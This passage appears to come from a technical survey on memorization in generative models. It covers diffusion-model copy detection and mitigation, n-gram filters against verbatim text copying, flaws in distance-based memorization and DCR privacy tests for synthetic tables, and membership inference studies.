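The method also needs the training set, or at least a searchable index of it, every time it generates an image. LAION-5B, the collection used to train Stable Diffusion, has billions of images, too many to compare one by one. Chen and colleagues used an existing index to retrieve the 1,000 images with the most similar CLIP embeddings, then compared only those using SSCD. CLIP often fails to find the source of a partial copy. An operator can avoid most of the searching by supplying a list of images to protect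 and having the sampler check every output against only those. Outsiders can't apply the full method to a model whose training data are secret.

The similarity measure is the only part of the corrections that is specific to images. *Mitigating data replication in text-to-audio generative diffusion models through anti-memorization guidance* (2025) applies the same three corrections to models that generate sound from text.

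### Delaying the guidance

A much simpler correction is to leave classifier-free guidance off for the first few steps. *Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization* (2024) describes an attraction basin, a region of noisy images from which guided denoising leads to the memorized picture. Without guidance, the sampler can drift out of this basin. A drop in the noise-prediction gap shows that it has left and that guidance can safely be turned on. A more forceful version first applies guidance in the opposite direction to push the image out of the basin.

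This fits the analysis by Kim and colleagues, since without early guidance much less of the training image enters the partly denoised picture.

With a fixed switch-on point, the method adds no time to generation. Gu and colleagues, who used it as a baseline for their method TACO, measured 0.95 seconds per image, against 0.97 for ordinary generation. However, a picture whose layout forms without guidance may not follow the prompt well. Lian and colleagues found that opposite guidance often produced objects unrelated to the prompt, and Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) noticed the same problem in *Broken Memories*, though both groups were promoting rival methods.

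### Attention patterns

Another signal comes from the cross-attention layers, where attention tends to concentrate on a few tokens when the prompt is memorized. Ren and colleagues proposed a detector in 2024 that uses entropy to measure how evenly attention is spread. In tests by Huang and colleagues with one image per prompt and a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 62% of memorized prompts over a complete run, while the noise-prediction gap caught 91%.

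Attention may be more useful for correcting copies than for detecting them, because rescaling it takes hardly any time. Lian and colleagues timed seven corrections on 500 images. The fastest, by Ren and colleagues, took 1,090 seconds but sometimes reduced copying only slightly. Lian and colleagues' own correction, which weakens a few attention heads, took 1,115 seconds.

Such timings are hard to compare across studies. Jeon and colleagues' 2025 method, which searches for better starting noise, took about 4 seconds per image in this comparison and 50 in Huang and colleagues' comparison.

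### The shape of the log-probability

At each noise level, a diffusion model implicitly assigns a probability to every possible noisy image. Reversing the sign of the model's noise prediction and rescaling it gives the score, which is the direction in which the logarithm of this probability rises fastest. A memorized image sits on a sharp peak in the log probability. Jeon and colleagues showed that the noise-prediction gap roughly measures how much the prompt sharpens that peak.

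Asthana and Belagiannis (2026) report in *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability* that a single measure of overall size works well only at high noise, where the log-probability landscape curves about equally in all directions. At low noise, the landscape is much steeper in some directions than in others. Overall size can't distinguish these cases because small values in some directions can offset a large value in another.

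They therefore add a signal that depends on direction. If the model has memorized the image, then at low noise the prompt and the unprompted model should both point towards it, so the prompt only reinforces a direction the model would take anyway. Their score combines the cosine of the angle between the two at low noise with the size of the gap at high noise:

$$M=\gamma_1\cos\!\left(s^{\Delta},\,s^{\varnothing}\right)_{t\approx0}+\gamma_2\left\lVert s^{\Delta}\right\rVert_{t\approx T}.$$

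Here $s^{\varnothing}$ is the unprompted score, $s^{\Delta}$ is the difference the prompt makes to it, and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set the weights. The program computes both terms from the starting noise, so it does not have to generate anything first.

This table gives their results for one image per prompt, again at a 1% false alarm rate. They took the accuracy figures for the three older detectors from Jeon and colleagues.

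| Detector | Caught, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Caught, Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Time for 10 prompts (version 1.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention entropy | 11.6% | 0% | 0.05 s |
| Noise-prediction gap | 89.6% | 73.9% | 0.40 s |
| Sharpness (Jeon and colleagues) | 90.8% | 74.0% | 5.40 s |
| Gap plus angle | 93.5% | 79.1% | 1.10 s |

The improvement over the plain gap is modest, and with four images per prompt the sharpness method did slightly better on version 2.0. The choice of ordinary prompts may matter about as much as the choice of detector. Both tests used Webster's 500 memorized prompts and only the first step, yet the plain gap caught 89.6% here and 76.0% in the original study.

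The theoretical argument about angles applies to nearly noise-free images, but the test program gives the network pure noise labeled as nearly clean. The network was not trained on such inputs, so the evidence for using the angle comes from the experiments.

Asthana and Belagiannis also used their score in place of the gap when adjusting prompts. At the same level of prompt match and image quality, the outputs resembled the training images less than those from the original adjustment.

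### Degraded outputs

Memorized pictures sometimes come out visibly damaged, with oversharpened edges and broken textures. Huang and colleagues traced this to overshoot from guidance, which changes the picture too much in one step. Stable Diffusion 1's default sampler, PNDM, makes the damage worse because each of its steps combines the last four predictions, which carries an excessive change forward. With DDIM, another common sampler, the finished pictures look normal, but the steps that lead to them are still abnormally large.

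The size of each step can therefore help detect memorization. Huang and colleagues measured the normal range at every step with 50 ordinary captions, and flag a picture whose change falls too many standard deviations outside it. This works about as well as the noise-prediction gap. With one image per prompt, it detected 92.2% of memorized prompts in the first three steps, compared with 91.6% for the gap.

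This method lets the sampler correct the problem without starting again. If both the latest change and the estimated final image have abnormal magnitudes, the sampler scales the estimate back to its usual magnitude and continues. In severe cases, it also forces the noisy image and every later change back into their normal ranges. Applying this stronger correction to mild cases damaged the pictures and brought back traces of the memorized image.

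On Stable Diffusion 1.4, this method left no outputs with an SSCD similarity above 0.5 and added about 0.01 seconds to the usual 1.74 seconds per image. Adjusting the prompt took 2.47 seconds and left many copies, because the adjustment acts only at the start and the picture can later drift back towards the training image. Constant monitoring probably explains much of the difference. The result still depends on the same SSCD threshold as anti-memorization guidance, so some template copies may remain.

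### Correcting only the copied region

All these corrections act on the whole picture, even if the model has copied only part of it, such as a sofa. TACO, which Gu and colleagues published in October 2026, first maps the copied area and then concentrates the correction there. The map shows how sharply the prompt's contribution responds to small changes at each point of the image. In copied regions, this response becomes strong in the last few denoising steps and stays in the same place. TACO averages it over the last two of 50 steps, which suppresses spots that appear only briefly.

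To test the maps, Gu and colleagues compared them with masks of the truly copied regions. The score is the area that the map and the mask share, divided by the area that either covers. For partly copied images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, TACO scored 0.94, the best earlier method 0.92 and a method based on attention 0.69. Marking the entire picture as copied would score 0.56. These scores are all somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose each method's cut-off on the same images they used for the test.

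TACO modifies an existing correction, such as delayed guidance or an adjustment of the starting noise, so that it acts more strongly where the map's values are higher. It improved the balance between copying and quality for all four corrections tested, on both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0.

The signal appears only at the end, so the sampler has to generate one complete picture before it has a map to use. Gu and colleagues made one map per prompt and reused it for ten pictures, which added 0.2 to 0.4 seconds per picture. Reuse makes sense for template copies, where the copied part tends to stay in place, but someone who wants only one picture would have to wait for two to be generated.

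### Blocking copied text

Text allows a stricter check, because a program can look up whether a run of words occurs in the training set. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues tested this in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022). Before the model writes a token, the program checks whether that token would complete an n-gram (a run of $n$ consecutive tokens) from the training data. If it would, the model has to use a different token. A full list of n-grams would take too much memory, so the program uses a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses a listed n-gram but occasionally reports one that isn't there. Such an error only rules out a harmless token.

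The output then cannot contain $n$ consecutive tokens from the training data, but it can still be effectively a copy. For example, if the training data contains the sentence "the ferry left the old harbour at dawn", each word is a token, and the filter blocks every run of four, the model can't write "the" after "the ferry left". It might write "our" instead and then return to the original with "old harbour at". It can't write "dawn" next, so it writes "daybreak". The result, "the ferry left our old harbour at daybreak", passes the filter.

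Longer passages can get past the filter in the same way. With $n=10$, changing every tenth token is enough, so a 50-token passage can pass with five changes and remain 90% identical. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues would still count it as a near-verbatim copy. Models easily return to a memorized passage after an odd word, because one word changes little of the context. Ippolito and colleagues also found that small changes to the prompt's style could get around the filter. For example, a prompt in capital letters can lead the model to continue a memorized text in capitals, which no longer matches the stored version.

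A smaller $n$ forces more changes to copied text but also blocks more text that matches only by chance. Nasr and colleagues found that chance overlaps can run to 25 tokens, so a limit of 10 will sometimes block them. With a limit of 50, copied text passes if one token in every 50 is changed.

The filter also makes the standard extraction test uninformative. If the filter's limit is 50 tokens or fewer, the model cannot reproduce a 50-token suffix exactly, so its measured extraction rate is zero however much it has memorized. Developers who use such a filter have to test for near-copies or test the model with the filter switched off.

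## Measuring copying in tables by distance

Tables have no natural equivalent of the pixel distance between two images. To measure how close two rows are, a tester has to decide how a ten-year difference in age compares with a change from "married" to "divorced". The choice of distance strongly affects how much copying a test finds. One published measure classifies between 19% and 98% of the rows from a popular table generator as memorized, while another finds almost no sign of copying by the same generator.

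### The mixed distance

*Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models for Tabular Data* combines numerical and categorical columns in one formula. For a generated row $x$ and a training row $x'$, the distance is

$$d(x,x')=\frac{1}{M}\left(\text{norm}\!\left(\sqrt{\sum_{i\in\text{num}}(x_i-x'_i)^2}\right)+\sum_{j\in\text{cat}}\mathbf 1[x_j\neq x'_j]\right),$$

where $M$ is the number of columns. The first term is the Euclidean distance over the numerical columns, which "norm" rescales to lie between 0 and 1 by subtracting the smallest such distance and dividing by the range. The second term counts the categorical columns in which the two rows differ.

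To compute the memorization ratio, the study generates as many rows as there are training rows. As with images, a generated row counts as memorized if its nearest training row is less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

About 20% of the rows that TabSyn generated from Default, a table of Taiwanese credit card clients, counted as memorized. The figure was 28% for Shoppers (visits to online shops), 29% for Adult (US census records) and 80% for Magic (telescope measurements of particle showers). TabDDPM came within four percentage points of TabSyn on Default, Shoppers and Adult, so the share of memorized rows depended much more on the table than on which of these two models generated them.

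The ratio generally rose during training and then levelled off. On the Default and Adult datasets, TabSyn's ratio levelled off after about 500 passes over the data. TabDDPM's ratio fluctuated for much longer, up to 4,000 passes.

The study also trained TabSyn on random samples of each table, and samples of 0.1% of the rows gave higher ratios on all four. On Shoppers the ratio was already noticeably higher with 10% of the rows, while on Magic the increase became prominent only at 0.1%. For Default, 0.1% is about 24 rows, few enough for a network to store them all.

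### How one category can outweigh the numbers

The numerical columns together add at most 1 to the sum in the formula, and each mismatched category adds 1. A row can therefore count as a copy of a training row even if their numbers are very different.

Take a table with four columns in which the numerical distances run from 0 to 100:

| Row | Age | Weekly hours | Occupation | Marital status | Distance to the generated row |
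|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 50 | 60 | clerk | married | |
| Training row A | 30 | 40 | clerk | married | 0.07 |
| Training row B | 50 | 60 | clerk | divorced | 0.25 |

The numerical distance to A is $\sqrt{20^2+20^2}\approx28.3$, which becomes 0.283 after rescaling and 0.07 after dividing by four. B has the same numbers as the generated row but differs in one category, so its distance is 1/4. If no other training row is closer than B, the ratio of A's distance to B's is 0.283, and the generated row counts as a copy of A even though A is 20 years younger and works 20 hours less.

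Suppose the nearest row matches every category and the second nearest differs in one. If their rescaled numerical distances are $a$ and $b$, the ratio is $a/(1+b)$, which is below one third whenever $a$ is, whatever the value of $b$.

Some published examples of memorized rows match a training row in every category but differ widely in age and working hours. One row that TabSyn generated from Adult describes a 50-year-old who works 60 hours a week. It counts as memorized, with a ratio of 0.17, although the nearest training row describes a 67-year-old who works 40. *A Closer Look on Memorization in Tabular Diffusion Model* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by largely the same team, presents a 55-year-old who works 68 hours as a copy of a 42-year-old who works 42. In each case, the model may have learned a rare combination of categories from that one training row, but the distance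 alone can't establish this.

Another weakness of the numerical part is that the formula does not rescale each column separately. One column in Adult is a sampling weight, an estimate of how many people each census record represents, and its values reach nearly 1.5 million. In the example of the 55-year-old, the weights differ by only 660, yet age and hours together account for about 0.2% of the squared distance. The two papers print five pairs, each with one training row and one row from an untreated model, and in four of them the weights are within 3,000 of each other. Unless the program rescales the columns beforehand, two rows in Adult are numerically close mostly when their sampling weights are similar.

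### Which pairs set the scale

The normalization uses the smallest and largest numerical distances, but the definition does not specify which pairs of rows to include. It refers only to a "sample pair distance index", which could cover all pairs of generated and training rows or only the pairs that involve one generated row.

If each generated row has its own scale, the numerically nearest training row always gets a numerical distance of zero. If that training row also matches every category, the total distance is zero and the generated row counts as memorized, however different the actual numbers are. With a scale taken from all pairs, the numerically nearest training row usually keeps a small positive distance.

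Results for Wilt, a table of measurements from satellite images of trees, suggest that each generated row may have had its own scale. Wilt has five numerical columns and one categorical column, which records whether a tree is diseased. Only 74 of its 4,889 rows describe diseased trees. If each generated row had its own scale, it would count as memorized whenever the training row nearest to it in the numerical columns had the same label. Two rows picked at random have the same label about 97% of the time, so a generator that had memorized nothing should score about 97% or more. Fang and colleagues report 98.48% for TabDDPM.

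Magic also consists almost entirely of numerical columns, but its two classes are more evenly balanced, so the nearest row would have the wrong label more often. That fits its lower ratio of 80%. This is only an inference from the published figures, and confirming it would require checking the program.

### What chance alone produces

Even with a well-chosen distance, some new rows will fall below the threshold by chance, at the rate already given for images: $3^{-m}$ in $m$ dimensions. To see why, let $R$ be the distance to the second-nearest training row. If the model has memorized nothing and the training rows nearby are spread evenly, the nearest one is equally likely to be anywhere within a ball of radius $R$. The probability that it lies within $R/3$ is the ratio of the two volumes:

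$$\Pr\left[r<\tfrac13\right]=\frac{(R/3)^m}{R^m}=\left(\frac13\right)^m.$$

The same argument gives $\tau^m$ for any other threshold $\tau$. The study also reports Mem-AUC, the average of the memorization ratio over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Its chance value is $\int_0^1\tau^m\,d\tau=1/(m+1)$.

| Dimensions $m$ | New rows that count as memorized | Mem-AUC by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0.50 |
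| 2 | 11% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 3.7% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.4% | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.002% | 0.09 |

A table with many columns can still have a low dimension $m$, because $m$ is the number of independent directions in which nearby rows differ. Closely related columns, such as a client's bills in successive months, add little to $m$. If one column dominates the distance, as the sampling weight seems to in Adult, $m$ is close to one.

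A new row that matches many training rows in Adult in every category would then count as memorized about a third of the time. TabDDPM's memorization ratio on Adult is similar, at 31%, but this could be a coincidence because other new rows behave differently. A new row that matches exactly one training row in every category nearly always counts as memorized. If no training row matches in every category, the two nearest typically differ from the new row in the same number of categories, so the ratio of their distances is close to one and the new row rarely counts as memorized.

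*Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models for Tabular Data* defends the threshold by showing that the ratios at thresholds of one half, one third and one quarter correlate strongly with each other, and that the ratio at one third correlates with Mem-AUC. These correlations show that the result depends little on the threshold. They don't show that the scores measure memorization, because chance matches raise all of them together.

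Chance could also explain part of the rise during training. An untrained generator produces unrealistic combinations of categories that match no training row. As it improves, more of its rows match some training row in every categorical column, and some of those will count as memorized even if the model has only learned the general patterns. Chance is a less likely explanation for the higher ratio with 24 rows of Default, because a new row would rarely match any of those 24 in all 11 categorical columns.

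Fang and colleagues used the ratio to follow individual training rows while TabDDPM trained. A small share of the rows accounted for a large share of the apparent copies. These rows also switched more often between counting as memorized and not, which the researchers describe as forgetting. Such switches could also come from sampling, because each check uses a new batch of generated rows, and a training row counts as memorized if the ratio for even one of them falls below the threshold.

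As with duplicated photographs, the ratio misses an exact copy of a row that occurs twice in the training table, because both distances are zero. This is the right result for a common record, such as that of a young man with a broken wrist, but the wrong one for the Fabry patient's record if a hospital entered it twice by mistake.

### Comparing training rows with held-out rows

Held-out rows offer a way to separate copying from chance. The DCR share, named after the distance to closest record, is the fraction of generated rows that are nearer to the training data than to held-out data:

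$$\text{share}=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\mathbf 1\!\left[\min_{y\in\text{train}}d(x_g,y)<\min_{h\in\text{held-out}}d(x_g,h)\right],$$

where $G$ is the number of generated rows. If the two sets come from the same source and are equally large, a generator that has memorized nothing should score about 50%. The sizes matter, since with 24,000 training rows and 3,000 held-out rows the same generator would score about 89%.

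The two papers report both measures for untreated models, and the DCR shares are mostly close to 50%.

| Table | Generator | Memorization ratio | DCR share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | CTGAN | 12.8% | 49.5% |
| Default | TVAE | 17.2% | 51.3% |
| Default | TabDDPM | 19.3% | 49.1% |
| Default | TabSyn | 20.1% | 51.1% |
| Shoppers | CTGAN | 19.8% | 48.5% |
| Shoppers | TVAE | 23.2% | 43.3% |
| Shoppers | TabDDPM | 31.4% | 51.4% |
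| Shoppers | TabSyn | 27.7% | 52.5% |
| Adult | CTGAN | 21.7% | 49.1% |
| Adult | TVAE | 30.8% | 48.8% |
| Adult | TabDDPM | 31.0% | 51.6% |
| Adult | TabSyn | 29.3% | 50.4% |
| Cardio | TabDDPM | 24.6% | 49.9% |
| Wilt | TabDDPM | 98.5% | 52.5% |

The two measures give very different estimates of copying. Suppose a fraction $c$ of the generated rows are copies, which are always closer to the training data, and the rest are equally likely to be closer to either set. The expected share of rows closer to the training data is then $c+(1-c)/2=(1+c)/2$. TabDDPM's share of 51.6% on Adult corresponds to about 3% copies, compared with a memorization ratio of 31%. On Wilt, the share corresponds to about 5% copies, compared with a ratio of 98.5%. If nearly all of the Wilt rows were near-copies, the share should be close to 100%.

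Even these low estimates are uncertain. TVAE scored 43% on Shoppers, and memorization can't push the share below 50%, so other differences between the training and held-out sets, or ties between them, could shift the share by several points. But those effects are too small to reconcile the two measures, so most of the rows that count as memorized are probably not copies.

A DCR share near 50% also doesn't prove that a table is safe to publish. The share could be near 50% even if 3% of the rows generated from Adult, or about 900 rows, were copies. If a generator copied only ten patients' records, the share would barely change, however serious the copying was for those patients.

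### Pass-or-fail tests

Companies that sell synthetic data often use held-out rows for a simple privacy test. Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, describe three versions:

- **Distance to closest record (DCR).** The tester measures the distance from each synthetic row to its nearest training row, and does the same for held-out rows. The dataset passes if the 5th percentile of the synthetic distances is at least as large as that of the held-out distances.
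- **Nearest-neighbour distance ratio.** This applies the same comparison to the distance to the nearest training row divided by the distance to the second nearest. It is the relative distance ratio again, but with held-out rows in place of the fixed threshold of one third, so chance affects both sides of the comparison.
- **Identical-match share.** The dataset passes if it contains no more exact copies of training rows than the held-out data do.

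A dataset can pass the DCR test even if it contains many copies. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 rows, of which 40 are near-copies of patients' records with one number slightly changed. The 5th percentile is roughly the 50th-smallest distance. If the other 960 rows are noisy and fairly far from any real record, that distance can be large enough for the dataset to pass. The identical-match test would also miss the 40 rows, because none is an exact copy.

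Researchers also use the average distance to the nearest training row as a privacy score, assuming that a larger distance means better privacy. According to Yao and colleagues, papers on several leading generators, including GReaT, TabDDPM and TabDiff, used DCR as their only evidence on privacy.

Releasing the test results can expose training records. Ganev and De Cristofaro, cited by Yao and colleagues, showed that an attacker with repeated access to a generator and its privacy scores can reconstruct entire records.

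### Datasets that passed but leaked

Yao and colleagues checked the tests against membership inference attacks. They used CTGAN and two simpler generators on three tables: Adult, a bank's marketing records and the UK census. For each of the nine combinations, they attacked 100 unusual records and generated many datasets with and without each one, more than 10,000 in total.

In seven of the nine combinations, every dataset passed all three tests. The highest failure rate was 12%, for census data from BayNet, a generator that models how columns depend on each other. Yet in most combinations the attack reached an AUC of at least 0.6 for a significant fraction of the records, and for some it exceeded 0.8. AUC is the probability that the attack gives a higher score to a dataset made with the record than to one made without it, so random guessing gives 0.5. On the BayNet census data, the attack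 worked as well on the datasets that passed as on all the datasets.

Unusual records are easier to attack, so Yao and colleagues also tested all 1,000 training records in one combination, BayNet on Adult. The attack's AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 of them and at least 0.8 for 54. Every dataset had passed the DCR test, and using any other percentile up to the 10th instead of the 5th did not change the test's results.

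They found similar leaks in two diffusion models, TabDDPM and ClavaDDPM, which generates several linked tables. They trained ten models of each type, and all 20 datasets passed the DCR test. For each model, they tested the attack on 200 training records and 200 records outside the training data. Using only the generated data, the attack identified more than 5% of the training records for most models, with no false alarms. With access to the model, it identified more than 20% for all ten TabDDPM models and for more than half of the ClavaDDPM models.

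The average distance did not predict which datasets leaked more. If it were a good privacy score, a larger distance would go with a less successful attack, giving a clearly negative correlation. The correlations were as follows:

| Generator | Attack using only generated data | Attack using the model |
|---|---|---|
| TabDDPM | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| ClavaDDPM | 0.10 | −0.03 |

With ten models per generator, a correlation must be stronger than about ±0.63 before chance is an unlikely explanation. These figures therefore do not support using the average distance as a privacy score, but they are too imprecise to rule out a moderate relationship.

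Yao and colleagues also found no relationship across records for BayNet on Adult. This was almost inevitable, because the training sets they compared differed in only one or two rows, so the average distances could hardly vary. Still, the result illustrates the basic problem that an average over a whole dataset contains very little information about the risk to one person.

The record with the highest AUC, 0.94, shows how data can leak without any row being a near-copy. It belongs to the only person in Adult whose country of origin is "Holland-Netherlands". When CTGAN trained on this record, 92% of its synthetic datasets contained that value, and none did when the record was left out. Anyone who sees the value in a synthetic table can therefore conclude that this person was in the training data.

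This is memorization under the counterfactual definition, because the model's output depends on that one record. The distance tests miss it because country is only one of 15 columns. The synthetic rows with the value "Holland-Netherlands" differ from the person's record in other columns, and they are not the synthetic rows closest to it. A tester could add a check for unique values, but it would miss a person who can be identified only by a rare combination of common values.

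## Testing table generators with privacy attacks

Distance tests measure how close synthetic rows are to real ones, while privacy attacks start from a real person's record and measure how much someone could learn about that person from the synthetic table. Researchers run these attacks on public data, where they know which records the generator trained on, and measure how often the attacks succeed. A high success rate alone doesn't prove memorization, because a good synthetic table also helps an attacker guess facts about people who weren't in the training data.

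### Separating memorization from population patterns

Suppose a synthetic table preserves the pattern that married managers in their fifties with university degrees usually earn more than $50,000. Anyone who knows a man's age, job, education and marital status can then guess his income. The guess is just as accurate for a man whose record was not in the training data, so a correct guess is not evidence of memorization.

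Running the attack on both the training records and a held-out control gives the memorization gap:

$$\Delta=\text{success on training records}-\text{success on held-out records}.$$

If the tester assigns people to the two groups at random, the only systematic difference between the groups is that the generator trained on one of them. The gap therefore estimates an average of Feldman's memorization score, with the attack's chance of guessing the hidden value replacing the model's chance of labeling the example correctly. A gap near zero means that, on average, the attack would have done about as well without the target's record in the training data.

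### Reconstructing hidden values

*SoK* (Golob, Pentyala and De Cock, 2026) used the gap to compare 13 ways of making a table safe to publish. In its reconstruction task, the attacker has the published table and a few facts about a person, such as age, sex and education, and tries to fill in the person's other columns. Of the 14 attacks tested, most train an ordinary prediction model on the synthetic rows and use it to predict the person's missing values.

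They give more credit for guessing a rare value. If $q_i$ is the share of training records that have person $i$'s true value, the score for a column is

$$R=100\times\frac{\sum_i \mathbf 1[\text{guess for } i \text{ is correct}]/q_i}{\sum_i 1/q_i}.$$

If 75% of people have a low income and 25% a high one, guessing "low" for everyone is right 75% of the time but scores only 50.

The memorization test used 1,000 training rows from Adult. The attacker knew every column except income, which has two values. The scores below are averages over three attacks, and the table includes two traditional anonymization methods for comparison. Cell suppression drops records with rare combinations of known facts and publishes the rest unchanged, while rank swapping exchanges values between records.

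| Method | Training records | Held-out records | Memorization gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell suppression | 92.8 | 72.8 | +20.0 |
| Rank swapping | 81.4 | 68.3 | +13.1 |
| TabDDPM | 86.4 | 72.9 | +13.5 |
| Synthpop | 73.7 | 72.1 | +1.6 |
| TVAE | 63.3 | 63.4 | −0.1 |
| CTGAN | 51.2 | 50.7 | +0.5 |
| MST, differentially private ($\varepsilon=1$) | 54.9 | 54.7 | +0.2 |

TabDDPM's gap was about as large as that of rank swapping, which keeps many of the original values. It was also half the largest gap possible, because the attack scored 72.9 out of 100 on people the generator had not seen, so the gap could not exceed 27.1 points.

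Synthpop, a statistical program that generates a table one column at a time, is the best comparison. Its table was as useful as TabDDPM's for guessing the incomes of held-out people, but its gap was only an eighth as large. So in this test, preserving the link between income and the other columns did not require memorizing individuals. CTGAN's small gap is less impressive because the attack barely beat guessing on either group, which means its table contained almost no usable information about income.

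The six differentially private methods had gaps between −0.1 and +2.1 points, none distinguishable from zero. The noise these methods add can't fully explain the small gaps, since they were still about one point at $\varepsilon=1000$, where the formal guarantee provides almost no protection. The methods mostly preserve statistics about a few columns at a time, and Golob and colleagues argue that this limits how much an attacker can reconstruct. They did not test neural generators trained with DP-SGD, which might behave differently at a high $\varepsilon$.

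The attack mattered much less than the method used to generate the table. With 10,000 rows of Adult and six known facts, the strongest attack averaged 28.2 across the methods, and a random forest, a standard prediction model, averaged 26.5. The random forest's score ranged from 16.0 to 52.3 depending on the method. A better attack could find more, so every measured gap is a lower limit on what a table leaks.

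### Table size and unusual people

TabDDPM exposed its training records less when it had more of them. On Adult, the random forest's score fell from 48.6 with 1,000 rows to 38.9 with 10,000. On a health survey about diabetes, it fell from 75.1 with 1,000 rows to 47.7 with 100,000, not far above the 42.5 that comes from always guessing the most common value. These scores are for training records alone, so they also reflect patterns in the population. But more data should make a generator better at reproducing those patterns, which would raise the scores, so the fall is most likely due to less memorization. Cell suppression became riskier with more rows of the same survey. Its score rose from 58.6 to 87.1 because more records had enough lookalikes to be published unchanged.

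The risk also varies between people, which the average doesn't show. Golob and colleagues selected the 10% of people in Adult whose known facts were most unusual. With TabDDPM trained on 10,000 rows, the attack scored 3.4 times as high on them as on everyone else. It scored seven times as high on American Indian and Alaska Native people, who make up 1.1% of the table, as on white people. Memorization explains the higher scores on unusual people better than their simply being easier to guess, because with Synthpop the attack scored no higher on them than on the rest.

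Even the gap is an average, so a few memorized people may barely change it. CTGAN's gap was half a point, but Yao and colleagues showed that its output could reveal the presence of the one person from "Holland-Netherlands".

A distance test, which looks for near-copies, and a reconstruction test, which reconstructs hidden values, also flag different people. Golob and colleagues used both to rank 10,000 of TabDDPM's training records by how exposed they seemed. The two tests placed 3,269 records in opposite halves of their rankings, compared with about 5,000 expected if the rankings were unrelated. People flagged only by the distance test were mostly typical, with a rare hidden value and a near-exact copy in the synthetic table. Those flagged only by the reconstruction test were more often unusual and had no exact copy.

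### What drives leakage in diffusion models

Zamanlooy, Bassak and colleagues (2026), in *On Privacy in Data-Space Tabular Diffusion Models*, changed one training setting at a time to see which ones affect leakage. They tested TabDiff and a single-table version of ClavaDDPM on Czech bank transactions and on records of diabetes patients from US hospitals. By default, they trained the models on 20,000 transactions or 10,000 patient records.

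Their main attack, which won the MIDST contest in 2025, is a form of membership inference. It adds noise to a row and measures how well a diffusion model removes it, since models tend to do this better for rows they trained on. To learn which errors indicate that a row was in the training data, the team trained other models whose training rows they knew. They ran the attack both with access to the target model and with only the synthetic table it generated. They measured success as the share of training rows the attack identifies while wrongly flagging 10% of other rows, so guessing scores 10%.

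Longer training almost always raised the attack's success, and larger training tables sharply reduced it. Larger networks generally leaked more. These patterns held for both generators and both tables, and they agree with Bonnaire and colleagues' finding that image models copy when they train for too long on too few examples.

Part of the effect of table size may come from how often the model trains on each row. ClavaDDPM trains for a fixed number of steps, so it trains on each row of a 20,000-row table about 41,000 times, and doubling the table would halve that. But repetition alone doesn't explain the effect, because TabDiff also leaked less with more rows, and its default settings fix the number of passes over the table.

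The same difference in settings might explain the study's one contradictory result. Larger batches increased leakage in ClavaDDPM and mostly reduced it in TabDiff. With a fixed number of training steps, the model uses each row more often when batches are larger, whereas with a fixed number of passes through the data, it takes fewer steps. Zamanlooy and colleagues do not determine the cause.

Publishing more synthetic rows also made the attack that uses only the output more successful. The increase was steepest when ClavaDDPM was trained on a small table and generated ten times as many rows as it was trained on. A data owner can therefore reduce the risk after training by publishing fewer synthetic rows.

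### When the DCR share tracked the attacks

For ClavaDDPM, the DCR share generally changed in the same direction as leakage, rising above its ideal value with longer training and moving back towards it with larger tables. However, it understated how quickly leakage grew with training when the attacker had access to the model. It reflected the effect of network size for the patient records but not for the bank transactions.

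For TabDiff, the share stayed near its ideal value in almost every experiment, while the attack's success varied greatly. It would have given a data owner almost no help in telling a model that leaked little from one that leaked a lot.

The share also did not reflect the effect of publishing more rows, for either generator, because it is a proportion. If 1% of the rows are near-copies, a table of 10,000 rows contains about 100 near-copies and a table of 100,000 rows contains about 1,000.

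A second attack, which uses only the synthetic table and reference data from a similar population, confirmed the main results for ClavaDDPM. It combines three signals: distances to synthetic rows, estimates of how densely those rows cluster, and comparisons with other trained models. Distances alone were enough for the attack to succeed on the patient records. On the bank transactions, no single signal did much better than chance, but the attack succeeded when it combined them. This suggests that the leak in the bank data did not consist mainly of near-copies, which may be why the DCR share did not detect it.

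These conclusions are based on two to ten trained models per setting. They don't cover TabSyn, because nobody has yet developed a strong membership attack for generators that run diffusion on encoded rows. Low attack success against such a model is therefore little evidence that it is safe.

### Variation between tables, and a less expensive test

The same generator can leak a lot from one table and almost nothing from another. Pathak, Basak and Jana (2026), in *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators*, compared how far training and held-out records lie from their nearest synthetic row. A classifier using only that distance recognized TabDDPM's training records with 79.5% accuracy (guessing gives 50%) on hospital data from MIMIC-IV. On three other tables, its accuracy was between 50.1% and 51.6%. MIMIC-IV was the smallest table, with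 about 80,000 training rows against at least 285,000 for the others, so the result is consistent with generators leaking more from smaller tables.

One result is hard to explain by memorization, though. On the UK census, a generator with differential privacy appeared to leak more than the ordinary CTGAN, with an attack accuracy of 57.9% compared with 50.1%. Any difference between the two halves of the data, other than membership, could contribute to such scores.

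Stronger attacks can require hundreds of training runs, and one earlier study needed 75,000 records to test generators trained on 1,000. Scassola, Coser and Saccani (2026), in *ReMIA*, propose a test that needs only two runs:

1. Train the generator on two tables that share some records but also contain records of their own.
2. Train a classifier to tell the two synthetic tables apart.
3. Give the classifier the real records that appear in only one table, and check whether it can tell which table each came from.

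If the generator has memorized nothing, the classifier does no better than chance in the last step. Each group of records serves as the held-out control for the other. In experiments by Scassola and colleagues, the score rose and fell with the scores of stronger attacks. They work for a company that sells a synthetic data generator, and they included that generator in the tests, so an independent check would be useful.

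### Copied digits in tables written by language models

Language models write a record as a string of characters, so they can copy most of its digits and still produce values that are numerically far from the original. If the Fabry patient's bill of €18,206 became €98,206 in a synthetic row, the two amounts would be €80,000 apart but differ by only one character.

Ward, Gu and colleagues (2026) built a membership test on this idea in *When Tables Leak*. The test writes every row in the same format and computes the Levenshtein distance from a real record to each synthetic row, using characters instead of the tokens used in the earlier text studies. A real record that is unusually close to its nearest synthetic row was probably in the generator's input.

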